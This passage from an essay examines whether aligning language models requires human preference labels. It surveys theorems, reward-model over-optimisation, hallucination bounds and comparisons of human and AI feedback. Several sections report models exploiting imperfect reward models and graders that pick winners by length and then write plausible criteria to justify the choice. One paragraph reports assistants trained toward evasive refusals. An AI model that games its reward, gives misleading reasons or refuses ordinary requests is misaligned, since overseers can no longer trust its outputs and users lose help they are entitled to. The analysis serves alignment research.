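The theorem implies that somebody has to supply an assumption about how people's behaviour relates to what they value, but it doesn't prove that models need human labels. The assumption may take only one sentence to state. Human rankings need one too, because ranking two answers is also behaviour, and a contractor who clicks on answer A could in principle want B and always click on the wrong one. RLHF rules this out by using the Bradley–Terry formula, which assumes that people more often choose what they value more. Asking people to explain themselves doesn't completely establish what they value either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite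 experiments in which people's stated values changed with the order of the questions, and others in which participants revised their view of what was rational after hearing an argument.

### Has a pretrained model already absorbed human values?

A language model learns from text in which people often explain what they want and point out when someone has acted against their own interests. Writing is also behaviour, so the theorem still strictly applies. But a model that predicts advice columns, court judgments and novels well has learned a lot about how people interpret one another, including the assumptions they share. If asked about the man with the lottery tickets, it would probably answer much as his neighbours would. On this view, the model already contains the values, and training only has to bring them out, which might take little or no new feedback.

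This is a good reply as far as knowledge goes, but the same text includes writing by swindlers, flatterers and propagandists. A base model has learned to continue that too, so something has to pick out the good answers.

In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) analyse that step. They assume that, for every prompt, the starting model has at least some fixed probability of giving a good answer. If that probability is 10%, then 47 attempts are enough to include a good answer 99% of the time. The learner must learn from labelled examples how to choose a good answer from those attempts.

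Hanneke and colleagues prove that the learner can learn this if and only if the set of standards that might be the right one has a finite "alignment dimension". The definition uses pairs of answers, each pair with its prompt, in which one answer is marked good and the other bad. The dimension is the largest number of pairs for which every possible way of marking them agrees with some standard in the set. If it is infinite, no finite number of labels is sure to be enough. If it is zero, the standards never conflict over which of two answers to choose, and the learner needs no labels.

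If a model does absorb values during pretraining, this helps by narrowing the set of possible standards. Suppose two remain, one that requires a doctor to tell a frightened patient everything and one that requires her to hold some of it back. The model may represent both accurately, but someone or something still has to choose between them. The people who wrote the training text disagree about a great deal, so many such conflicts probably remain.

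How many labels are needed is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle. The theorem also assumes that every answer is either good or bad, and that the learner can only draw answers from the model. A developer can also ask the model to judge answers by a written principle, as in *Constitutional AI*. The labels don't have to come from people either, since the same mathematics covers automatic checks. So a pretrained model may well need little new human feedback, but the claim that it needs none is harder to defend, because somebody still has to choose the principle.

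### Raters who disagree

People disagree about which answers are good, yet a standard reward model gives each answer a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the scores learned through Bradley–Terry training rank answers by Borda count, a quantity from voting theory that is, in effect, an answer's average chance of winning a comparison against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly. But collecting more labels of the same kind won't stop the model from ranking answers this way, because the proof already assumes unlimited data.

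Suppose 60% of raters like short answers and 40% like detailed ones. The developer has three answers to the same question: a short one, a detailed one, and a rambling one that adds a page of digressions to the detailed one. The first group ranks them short, detailed, rambling. The second ranks them detailed, rambling, short.

| Answer | Beats short | Beats detailed | Beats rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
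| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks the detailed answer first, although most raters prefer the short one to either alternative. If the developer drops the rambling answer, which is nobody's favourite, the short answer wins 60% to 40%. The winner therefore depends on which other answers are in the comparison.

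The first group could also make the short answer come first by lying. If its members claim to prefer the rambling answer to the detailed one, the detailed answer's average falls to 40%, below the short answer's 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters in general have an incentive to lie about their preferences in this way.

Their example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students on low incomes. Suppose 80% of users are well off and value other content at 1 point each, while the remaining 20% value information about the grant at 20 points each. Averaged over all users, the grant information is worth 4 points and the other content 0.8. But comparisons record only which answer each person prefers, not how much it matters to them.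 The other content wins 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher, by ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39.

Anyone who calls human feedback necessary should therefore specify whose feedback they mean. InstructGPT's few dozen contractors, visitors to LMArena and the physicians behind HealthBench would give different rankings, and no theorem determines which group is right. A panel of AI judges that disagreed would produce the same effect, so this result doesn't favour people over machines. But a single AI judge trained on majority preferences may already disregard the low-income students' preferences before the chatbot's training begins, and finding out whether it does requires asking some of those students.

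Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which the reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer. They tried this on data that mixed two sets of judgments, one favoring helpful answers and the other favoring refusals of harmful requests. The method detected the conflict without labels showing which set each judgment came from. Knowing where people disagree is useful, but someone still has to decide what to do about it.

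### Over-optimising an imperfect reward model

Even if all raters agree, a reward model is trained on only a limited number of answers, and reinforcement learning moves the language model towards answers unlike those. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, from the InstructGPT project, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons from the gold model, then trained language models to score well on the smaller models and checked how the gold model scored the results.

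The smaller model's score kept going up, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence and measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point. R is the improvement in the gold score, α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces that gain. We can illustrate this with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2.

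| Distance d | Divergence d² | True improvement R |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.29 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 |
| 12 | 144 | 1.24 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |
| 25 | 625 | −1.09 |

The peak is where the slope, α − β log d − β, equals zero. That gives log d = α/β − 1, which is 2 here, so d is e², or about 7.4. The height of the peak is β times that distance, or 1.48. At d = 20.1 the model is only as good as it was before reinforcement learning, and beyond that it is worse.

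Fresh labels help because they cover the language model's current answers. Suppose that among the original answers the longer ones were usually better. The reward model learns to favour length, and the language model learns to write ever longer answers, past the point where length helps. New comparisons between these very long answers would correct the reward model's error.

Gao and colleagues also derived an estimate of how much this could help, though they didn't test it experimentally. If a developer splits the same distance into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and α and β stay the same, the score rises by β·d·log k. With four rounds, the score at d = 7.4 would go from 1.48 to 3.53, and the peak would be four times as far out and four times as high. By the same formula, a hundred rounds would raise the peak a hundredfold, which is absurd. The researchers warn that the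 formula must fail once there are too many rounds or the steps become too short.

Gao and colleagues fitted the law to experiments from 2022, choosing the formula after trying several. They expect it to fail near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They tested only two sizes of language model, and the larger one over-optimised no more than the smaller. NVIDIA, by contrast, later reported that its more capable models exploited reward models more. The gold model was right by definition, so the experiments leave out labellers' mistakes.

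Two later studies support the general pattern more than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, and used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. The formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the possible improvement depends on the number of comparisons, M. They proved an upper limit:

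improvement ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the largest divergence the developer allows, σ is the spread in quality among answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about any others. The learner can't do better than pick the best of those answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If p is 1 and K is large, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%.

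With no comparisons the limit is zero. This doesn't prove that preference labels are indispensable, because the result assumes that the starting model's choices are unrelated to quality and that a label on one answer gives no information about the quality of another. Someone who thinks a pretrained model has already learned human values would reject the first assumption, and the second is false for any reward model that generalises.

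Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard in their experiments and found that the best achievable score grew roughly with the square root of log M. For their smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well. Growth was still slow when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. However, they did not train a language model on these rewards, and no people took part. They only selected or reweighted answers that an existing model had already written.

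This evidence suggests that optimising hard against a fixed, imperfect reward model is risky. Corrections, a larger reward model or stopping early can reduce that risk. But in all three studies the corrections or the measure of quality came from a model, so none shows that the corrections must come from people. That depends on whether an AI judge is closer to what people want than the reward model it corrects. The slow growth in M also suggests that the first few thousand comparisons are worth far more than the last few thousand, at least while the language model stays near the answers those comparisons cover.

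### Why a model trained on true statements still makes false ones

A model can give false answers even when nobody disagrees about the facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining alone leads to some false statements, even when the training text contains no errors.

Their argument turns the language model into a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid. Let E be the set of plausible but false statements and V the set of valid ones, with |E| and |V| their sizes. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Half of the test statements come from valid training text, and half are random errors. The classifier can go wrong in two ways:

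- It can accept a false statement. Each false statement it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts a tenth of them, the model generates those statements at least a tenth of the time.
- It can reject a valid statement. Suppose the rejected ones make up a tenth of the training text. A well-calibrated model also gives statements below the threshold about a tenth of its probability. If valid statements are rare compared with false ones, they can account for little of this, so most of what the model generates there is false.

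Together these give the bound

error rate ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up only half of the test. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the threshold, which is the difference between how often statements above the threshold appear in the model's output and in the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because when δ is large, rescaling the model's probabilities could alone improve its predictions.

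A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If the classifier is wrong about 10% of birthday statements and δ is 0.01, the model gets at least 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.01, or about 18%, of birthdays wrong.

Facts that appear only once in training are a particularly clear case. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts are missing from the training text with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which uses the share of observations that occur exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, a base model should get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong. A correction for sample size lowers this guaranteed minimum by about 12 percentage points with a million examples,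 but only about 1.5 with a hundred million. The model is unlikely to get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears many times in the training text.

Truth in these proofs depends on the training text. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier version of the framework, a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it generates a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a correct one. The 2025 version separates true from false but assumes the training text contains only truths. Real text has errors, and a model may repeat them, so Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates in practice.

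The bound applies to calibrated base models and doesn't involve people. It implies that something after pretraining has to deal with rarely stated facts. Human feedback might do this, but so might a search tool or training to abstain.

### When guessing pays

Many developers do train models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues think the field's grading works against this training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of a point instead of none, so guessing is always the better policy under this scoring. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine graded answers this way.

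They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is c, answering earns on average

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

Abstaining earns zero, so answering pays when this is positive. Multiplying by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t. The term ct appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves c > t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 and 0.9 means 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but the formula gives 3.)

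The penalty for errors can change which model scores higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of its models on a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and abstained on the other 52%. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone. If each correct answer earns 1 point and each error loses 1, the older model scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4.

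A computer can apply this rule without any human preference labels, provided that it has an answer key. Choosing t, however, requires a judgment about how many right answers make up for one wrong answer, and that number should be different for a film quiz and for a dose of bicarbonate. The rule also assumes that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model assigns 95% confidence to answers that are right only 60% of the time, it will answer at t = 0.9 and lose an average of 3 points per question. Even a perfectly calibrated model will be wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence.

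### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the stronger claim that no language model can be free of hallucinations. Their proof uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinities are larger than others. They set up a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, and fill in each model's answers. They then define the "truth" so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once, and a slightly different construction makes every model wrong infinitely often.

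The proof shows that for every model, one can construct a possible set of correct answers on which it fails. It doesn't show that the model fails on the questions people ask about the actual world. Xu and colleagues do name some fixed problems on which every model must fail, such as deciding whether one logical statement follows from another, which no computer program can do in every case. But infinitely many failures can still be rare. A model that failed only on questions more than a million words long would fail on infinitely many questions, but not on any that users ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes a similar argument in reply to Xu and colleagues.

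The more basic objection is that a system can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe one that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". Xu and colleagues concede that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, and that their theorem doesn't apply to models with access to outside knowledge. They still conclude that language models need aids such as guardrails, knowledge bases or human control before anyone uses them to automate safety-critical decisions. That may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which gives no error rate and doesn't compare models with the people who would check them.

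The claim that hallucination is inevitable is therefore a poor argument for human oversight. But this doesn't support vendors who claim to need no safeguards, because a system that avoids false answers by abstaining has to detect when it is likely to be wrong, and abstaining is itself a safeguard against hallucination.

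## Experiments that compare human feedback with AI feedback

The most direct way to test whether preference labels must come from people is to train the same model twice, once on human labels and once on AI labels, and compare the two versions. In the best-known such experiment, on short, everyday tasks, AI labels did about as well as human ones and sometimes better. But the AI version had more human help than its name suggests, and people still had to judge which version was better.

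### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* replaced only the human labels about harm. People still supplied the labels about helpfulness, and in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) point out that the reward model learned from human and AI labels together. The method also adds a supervised phase before the reinforcement learning. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers to prompts, and the developer fine-tunes it on the rewritten answers.

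Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harmfulness that Anthropic had collected earlier. It was also less harmful than they were at any given level of helpfulness. The earlier labels had a known fault because, according to Anthropic (2023), crowdworkers often reward evasive answers to unethical requests, and an assistant that replies "I can't answer that" to every question is harmless but useless.

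This was good evidence that a developer could do without human labels for harm. It was weaker evidence that AI labels are better than human ones, because Anthropic had also added the written principles and the rewriting phase. Any of these changes could explain the improvement.

### Google's head-to-head test

Lee and colleagues, at Google, compared human and AI labels while changing little else. They used three public datasets of human comparisons between pairs of answers: about 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and over 40,000 comparisons of conversational replies each for helpfulness and harmlessness. PaLM 2 Large then judged the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human choices and another on the AI's, and used each to train a copy of a much smaller model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

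PaLM 2 Large had been trained to follow instructions but had never gone through reinforcement learning. Its labels therefore didn't just reproduce preferences learned in an earlier round of RLHF, as GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3 may have done.

People ranked the summaries and the replies on the helpfulness task from best to worst, and rated each reply on the harmlessness task as harmless or harmful.

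| Task and measure | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels | AI version against human version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model | 73% | 71% | 50% |
| Helpful replies: preferred to the starting model | 64% | 63% | 52% |
| Harmless replies: rated harmless (starting model 64%) | 76% | 88% | Not ranked |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant. Raters judged about 2,000 sets of answers, spread over several comparisons, with three raters for each set. Their agreement was between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. If one comparison used 500 sets, chance could move a win rate of 50% by about 4 points in either direction. The experiment therefore rules out a large advantage for human labels on these tasks, but not a small one.

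Part of the improvement over the starting model was due to longer summaries. Both trained models wrote summaries of a little over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model. After a statistical adjustment for length, raters preferred the AI-trained version to the starting model 59% of the time and the human-trained version to the starting model 61% of the time. They preferred the AI-trained version to the human-trained one 47% of the time. The adjustment is imperfect, and a longer summary may be better because it covers more of the post.

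Lee and colleagues also noticed that the human-trained model sometimes invented plausible details that the AI-trained one didn't. One summary said the post's writer was 20, though the post never mentioned an age. The AI-trained model was sometimes less fluent. But when people ranked 70 pairs of summaries without knowing which model produced them, their rankings showed no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

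The AI version still used human labels. The researchers tried about a dozen ways of prompting the labeller, checked each against 3,000 to 4,000 human choices per task, and used whichever agreed best. The best prompt beat the simplest one by only 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points of agreement, so they could probably have skipped comparing prompts. But without the human choices, they wouldn't have known whether the labeller was any good.

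With the best prompt, PaLM 2 Large agreed with people on 78% of pairs of summaries. Lee and colleagues measured this only on pairs where the human annotator was confident, which are presumably easier. They compare the result with an estimate that people agree with one another 73% to 77% of the time. By that comparison the AI looks as reliable as a person, but it might do worse than people if both were tested on the same kind of pairs.

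"RLAIF vs. RLHF" estimates that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling, which is a strong reason to use it even if it is slightly worse. But adding AI labels may not help a developer who has already paid for human ones. A summariser trained on both kinds beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, and the difference was not statistically significant.

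### Random errors and shared errors

In another test, PaLM 2 Extra-Small labelled the training data for a model of its own size. It agreed with people on only 63% of summaries, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Yet people preferred the model trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time. Poor labels can produce a good model if enough of the mistakes cancel out, which depends on the kind of mistakes.

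Suppose five people compare the same two answers. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three of them are right is

0.7⁵ + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² ≈ 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 ≈ 0.84

With nine such people, the majority would be right about 90% of the time.

An AI grader that is right 80% of the time is better than any one of these people. If its mistakes were also random, a majority of five attempts would be right 94% of the time. But if it makes the same mistakes every time, accuracy stays at 80% however many attempts it makes. Repetition can even lower agreement with people, as it did when Lee and colleagues had their AI labeller reason about each pair several times and averaged the verdicts.

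People share biases too, as Anthropic's experience with evasive answers suggests. Suppose that raters are still right 70% of the time overall, but that on one pair in ten every rater wrongly picks the same evasive answer. The majority of five is then right 83% of the time, almost as often as if their mistakes were independent, but adding raters can never raise that above 90%. The accuracy of a small panel could therefore easily make its members' mistakes look independent when they aren't.

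Random labelling mistakes mostly slow learning down. If people prefer accurate answers and a labeller picks the wrong one at random a third of the time, the accurate answers still win most comparisons, and a reward model with enough data will rank them higher. If the labeller instead consistently picks the longer answer, the reward model learns to reward length, and more labels from the same source reinforce that error.

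### Known biases of AI graders

Position bias is the easiest bias to measure. Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries to the AI labeller twice, in opposite orders. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always the second. Averaging the verdicts from both orders largely corrects this bias, because the experimenter knows which answer came first.

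Length bias is harder to correct because a longer answer may also be a better one. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a third bias, a preference for answers from models similar to the judge. If a developer uses one family of models to write answers, label them and grade the final result, a general preference for that family's style would show up as high quality. Detecting this bias requires a judge from outside the family, such as a person.

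Training can make a grader rely more on shortcuts. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe how a grader rewarded only for picking the right winner can learn to judge by length or formatting, then write plausible criteria to justify its choice. They instead have the grader first list the differences between the two answers and mark each as material or immaterial. A factual error is material, but decorative formatting is not unless the user asked for it. The grader then writes its criteria from the material differences alone. In training, it is rewarded only if it picks the right winner and its differences match a reference list. Another model wrote the reference lists, and the researchers kept only those that had led to the choice already recorded in the dataset.

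The grader's criteria come mostly from another model, and the recorded preferences are used only to check the verdicts those criteria lead to. If that model missed some kind of flaw but usually still picked the right winner, the grader would probably learn to miss it too.

### Many AI labels and a few human ones

A developer who can't afford to have people label everything can still have them label a sample and use it to correct the rest. Xia and colleagues do this with a modified form of DPO. An AI labels a large set of pairs. A smaller set has labels from both the AI and people, which shows how far the AI's labels mislead the training. The method then uses

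corrected loss = loss on the AI-labelled set − (loss on the shared pairs with AI labels − loss on the shared pairs with human labels)

The loss measures how badly the model in training fits a set of labels. Suppose it is 0.60 on the large set, and on the shared pairs it is 0.58 with the AI's labels and 0.66 with people's labels. The corrected loss is 0.60 − (0.58 − 0.66) = 0.68, which removes the advantage a model gains by copying the AI's mistakes. When the shared pairs come from a different source than the large set, the method also reweights the pairs to match the large set.

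In most of the experiments, Xia and colleagues randomly reversed 40% of the labels in a preference dataset to imitate a poor AI labeller, then restored the correct labels for a random fifth of the pairs. They compared their method with ordinary DPO on the mixed labels and with DPO on entirely correct ones. In the last test below, they used a weak model, Qwen3-1.7B, as the AI labeller and a much larger one, Qwen3-30B, in place of human labellers. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs.

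| Test | Win rate, mixed labels | Win rate, corrected method | Win rate, all labels correct | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Conversation | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Conversation, weak AI labeller | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

(The win rates for summaries and conversation are from the setting in which the models' answers varied least. The judges and opponents differ between rows.)

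On summaries and conversation, replacing four-fifths of the human labels lowered performance by less than two points. That is an impressive saving in human labels, but the errors were random reversals, which are easier to handle because they tend to cancel out. With a real model's mistakes, the method closed only 60% of the gap. This was only one test, and it differed in other ways too, but it most resembles what a developer would face.

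All of these tests use a human share of 20%, so they don't show how much further it could fall before quality dropped noticeably. Xia and colleagues also didn't compare this method with a model trained only on the 20% labeled by humans, which would have shown how much the AI labels added.

Their mathematical results for a related method suggest how much additional labels could help. With n human labels and N AI labels, the main term in their error bound that depends on the amount of data is proportional to √(1/n + 1/N). When AI labels far outnumber human labels, this term depends mostly on the number of human labels. With 1,000 human labels and 10,000 AI labels, for example, adding unlimited AI labels would reduce it by about 5%, while adding another 1,000 human labels would reduce it by about 26%.

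A developer might do better by choosing which pairs to send to people, such as those the AI is least sure about. But the AI would probably be wrong more often on those pairs, so the simple correction above would overstate its errors unless the developer reweighted the sample. Selecting pairs this way would also miss cases where the AI is confidently wrong, so the developer would still need to check some pairs at random.

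*DeDPO* (2026), another study of corrected AI labels, reports results that match or exceed those from training on human labels alone. However, it tested image generators, and preferences between pictures may be easier or harder to imitate than preferences between answers.

### Who decides which model is better

These experiments differ in how much they depended on people for the final verdict.

| Experiment | Human preference labels in training | Judge of the finished models |
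|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional AI* | For helpfulness, not for harm | Crowdworkers |
| Lee and colleagues, AI version | None, apart from those used to choose the prompt | Three human raters per item |
| Xia and colleagues, summaries and conversation | One pair in five | GPT-4o-mini |
| Xia and colleagues, weak AI labeller | None; a larger model stood in for people | The same larger model |

Lee and colleagues replaced human labels in training but kept human evaluation. Human raters read the summaries and judged the AI-trained summariser to be about as good as the human-trained one. If PaLM 2's labels favoured qualities that people don't value, the raters had a chance to notice. The result therefore supports training without human preference labels on similar tasks, but it doesn't support releasing a model that nobody has checked.

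An AI judge may miss the same errors as the labeller. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate how much such shared failures can matter for safety measures in general. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if they always fail at the same time.

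If an AI labeller and an AI judge each miss 10% of serious errors, 1% of those errors will get past both when their misses are independent, and 10% when they miss the same ones. Real pairs of models are probably somewhere in between, but a high score from the AI judge isn't enough to determine where. Someone has to check a sample of the judge's verdicts by some other means.

Judging the quality of a summary or the tone of a reply probably requires asking people, because a large part of the developer's goal is to produce text that people prefer. Lee and colleagues recommend that trained human experts remain the gold standard for preference labels in medicine, law and employment.

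### Benchmarks for reward models

Training a language model to test each new reward model is expensive, so researchers usually start with a benchmark. RewardBench gives the reward model a prompt with a better and a worse answer, and counts how often the model scores the better one higher. It covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. RewardBench 2 (2025) extended this kind of test to factuality and following instructions. RM-Bench is designed to catch reward models that respond to style more than content.

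A reward model that scores high on one test may score lower on another. In results collected in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a 27-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork scores 93.8% on RewardBench but 67.3% on RM-Bench.

The same researchers found that a grader can become more accurate while its reasons get worse. Their grader writes criteria, gives a verdict on each, and then picks a winner. Rewarding it only for picking the right winner raised its accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the accuracy of its verdicts on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. An AI derived the reference verdicts for the criteria from people's written comments. The researchers then added a separate model that judged one criterion at a time without seeing the grader's overall choice, along with guidance on how to write criteria. With both additions, the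 figures rose to 76.7% and 65.8%. A person who audits a grader by reading its explanations could therefore be misled, because a grader can pick the right winner for the wrong reasons.

Benchmark accuracy is also an imperfect guide to how useful a reward model will be. In the Google experiment, the reward model trained on human labels predicted people's choices better than the one trained on AI labels (79% against 74% on summaries), but the language models trained with the two reward models were equally good. Labels from the simplest prompt produced a more accurate reward model than labels from the detailed prompt, but a worse summariser.

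For long documents, even the benchmark's answer key may come from AI. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on research reports, many of them thousands of words long. They kept the reports in each comparison within 10% of each other in length, so that a preference for long answers wouldn't help. On pairs of reports, conventional reward models got at most 68% right, while GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge, got 92%. When picking the best of three, GPT-4.1 fell to 60%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got 91%.

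Two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, used detailed rubrics to produce the scores on which the correct answers were based. People who had doctorates or were studying for them then removed the cases in which their own assessment completely contradicted the AI's. This makes the remaining answers more trustworthy, but it also removes the cases most likely to expose a bias that AI judges share. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first overall, but the test can't show whether that is because it judges reports well or because it judges them like the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

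### Turning comments into yes-or-no criteria

Another way to reduce the cost of human feedback is to get more information from each person's judgment. A choice between two answers doesn't record why the person made it. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) introduces "binary flexible feedback", which turns people's written comments into criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't. For example, if a reviewer writes that some code fixes the bug but should explain the changed line, the comment becomes "resolves the issue: yes" and "includes inline comments: no".

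The comments came from HelpSteer3, the collection behind the reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano. More than 7,000 people had written them, with up to three commenting on each answer. The conversion had four main steps:

1. A DeepSeek model listed the criteria in each comment, marked each as met, unmet or partly met, and quoted the words that supported it.
2. Software discarded criteria whose quotation didn't appear in the comment, even approximately. This removed 2.2%.
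3. The researchers dropped criteria marked as partly met, since "partly" could mean almost anything.
4. They kept a criterion only if every other person who commented on that answer had raised something similar. A second model decided whether two phrases, such as "accuracy" and "correctness", were close enough in meaning.

Only about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million criteria remained, mostly because the agreement rule was strict. Three volunteers then checked 126 examples, and at least two volunteers supported the extracted criterion in 88.9% of them.

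The reward model learns to predict whether a response satisfies a given criterion, so a developer can choose criteria for a new task without collecting new labels. Wang and colleagues report that such models can outperform standard Bradley–Terry reward models trained on matched data, and that one scored 86.2% on RM-Bench. They also used the method to train Qwen3-32B, which then matched or exceeded OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on three general tests.

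Both methods use human feedback, so the comparison doesn't show whether AI-written comments would have worked as well. It does suggest that the number of human labels a developer needs depends a lot on what each label records. But if only one of three reviewers noticed that an answer was dangerous, the agreement rule would discard the warning.

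## Experiments in training without human labels

The strongest evidence that developers can leave people out of training comes from mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. In those fields, a model can improve a great deal without anyone comparing pairs of answers, and some experiments used no answer key. People still supplied other things, including much of the text that each base model had learned from.

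### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, starting from V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward had two equally weighted parts. The model earned one if its final answer passed an automatic check and the other if it put its reasoning and answer between the right markers, regardless of the content of the reasoning.

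R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 answers have the right format, so the format reward makes no difference, and 4 of them are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an A of +1.73 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets −0.58 and becomes less likely. If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so somebody has to find questions of suitable difficulty. DeepSeek trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions, which it counts as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 different questions, each with some way to check the answer.

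R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0%, the figure DeepSeek first reported.) Its answers also grew longer, and it went back to check earlier steps more often, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this.

However, DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base's training data included a good deal of worked reasoning, and that some of the web pages in it contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Some human feedback may therefore have reached R1-Zero indirectly.

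R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. DeepSeek added further training stages to make the released model, R1, more readable and more useful outside mathematics and code.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
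| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| General requests, with an AI judge (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

The extra stages did little for mathematics and may have hurt it, but they greatly improved responses to everyday requests. One addition was a reward for staying in one language. DeepSeek found that the reward slightly lowered performance but kept it because people prefer readable text.

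Most of this improvement doesn't prove that people had to supply preference labels, because the labels for the 66,000 answer pairs used to train R1's helpfulness reward model came from DeepSeek-V3. But where DeepSeek had no reliable automatic signal, it used human annotation to create example answers and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. So neither model is an example of a good general assistant made without human labels.

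### Problems that the model sets itself

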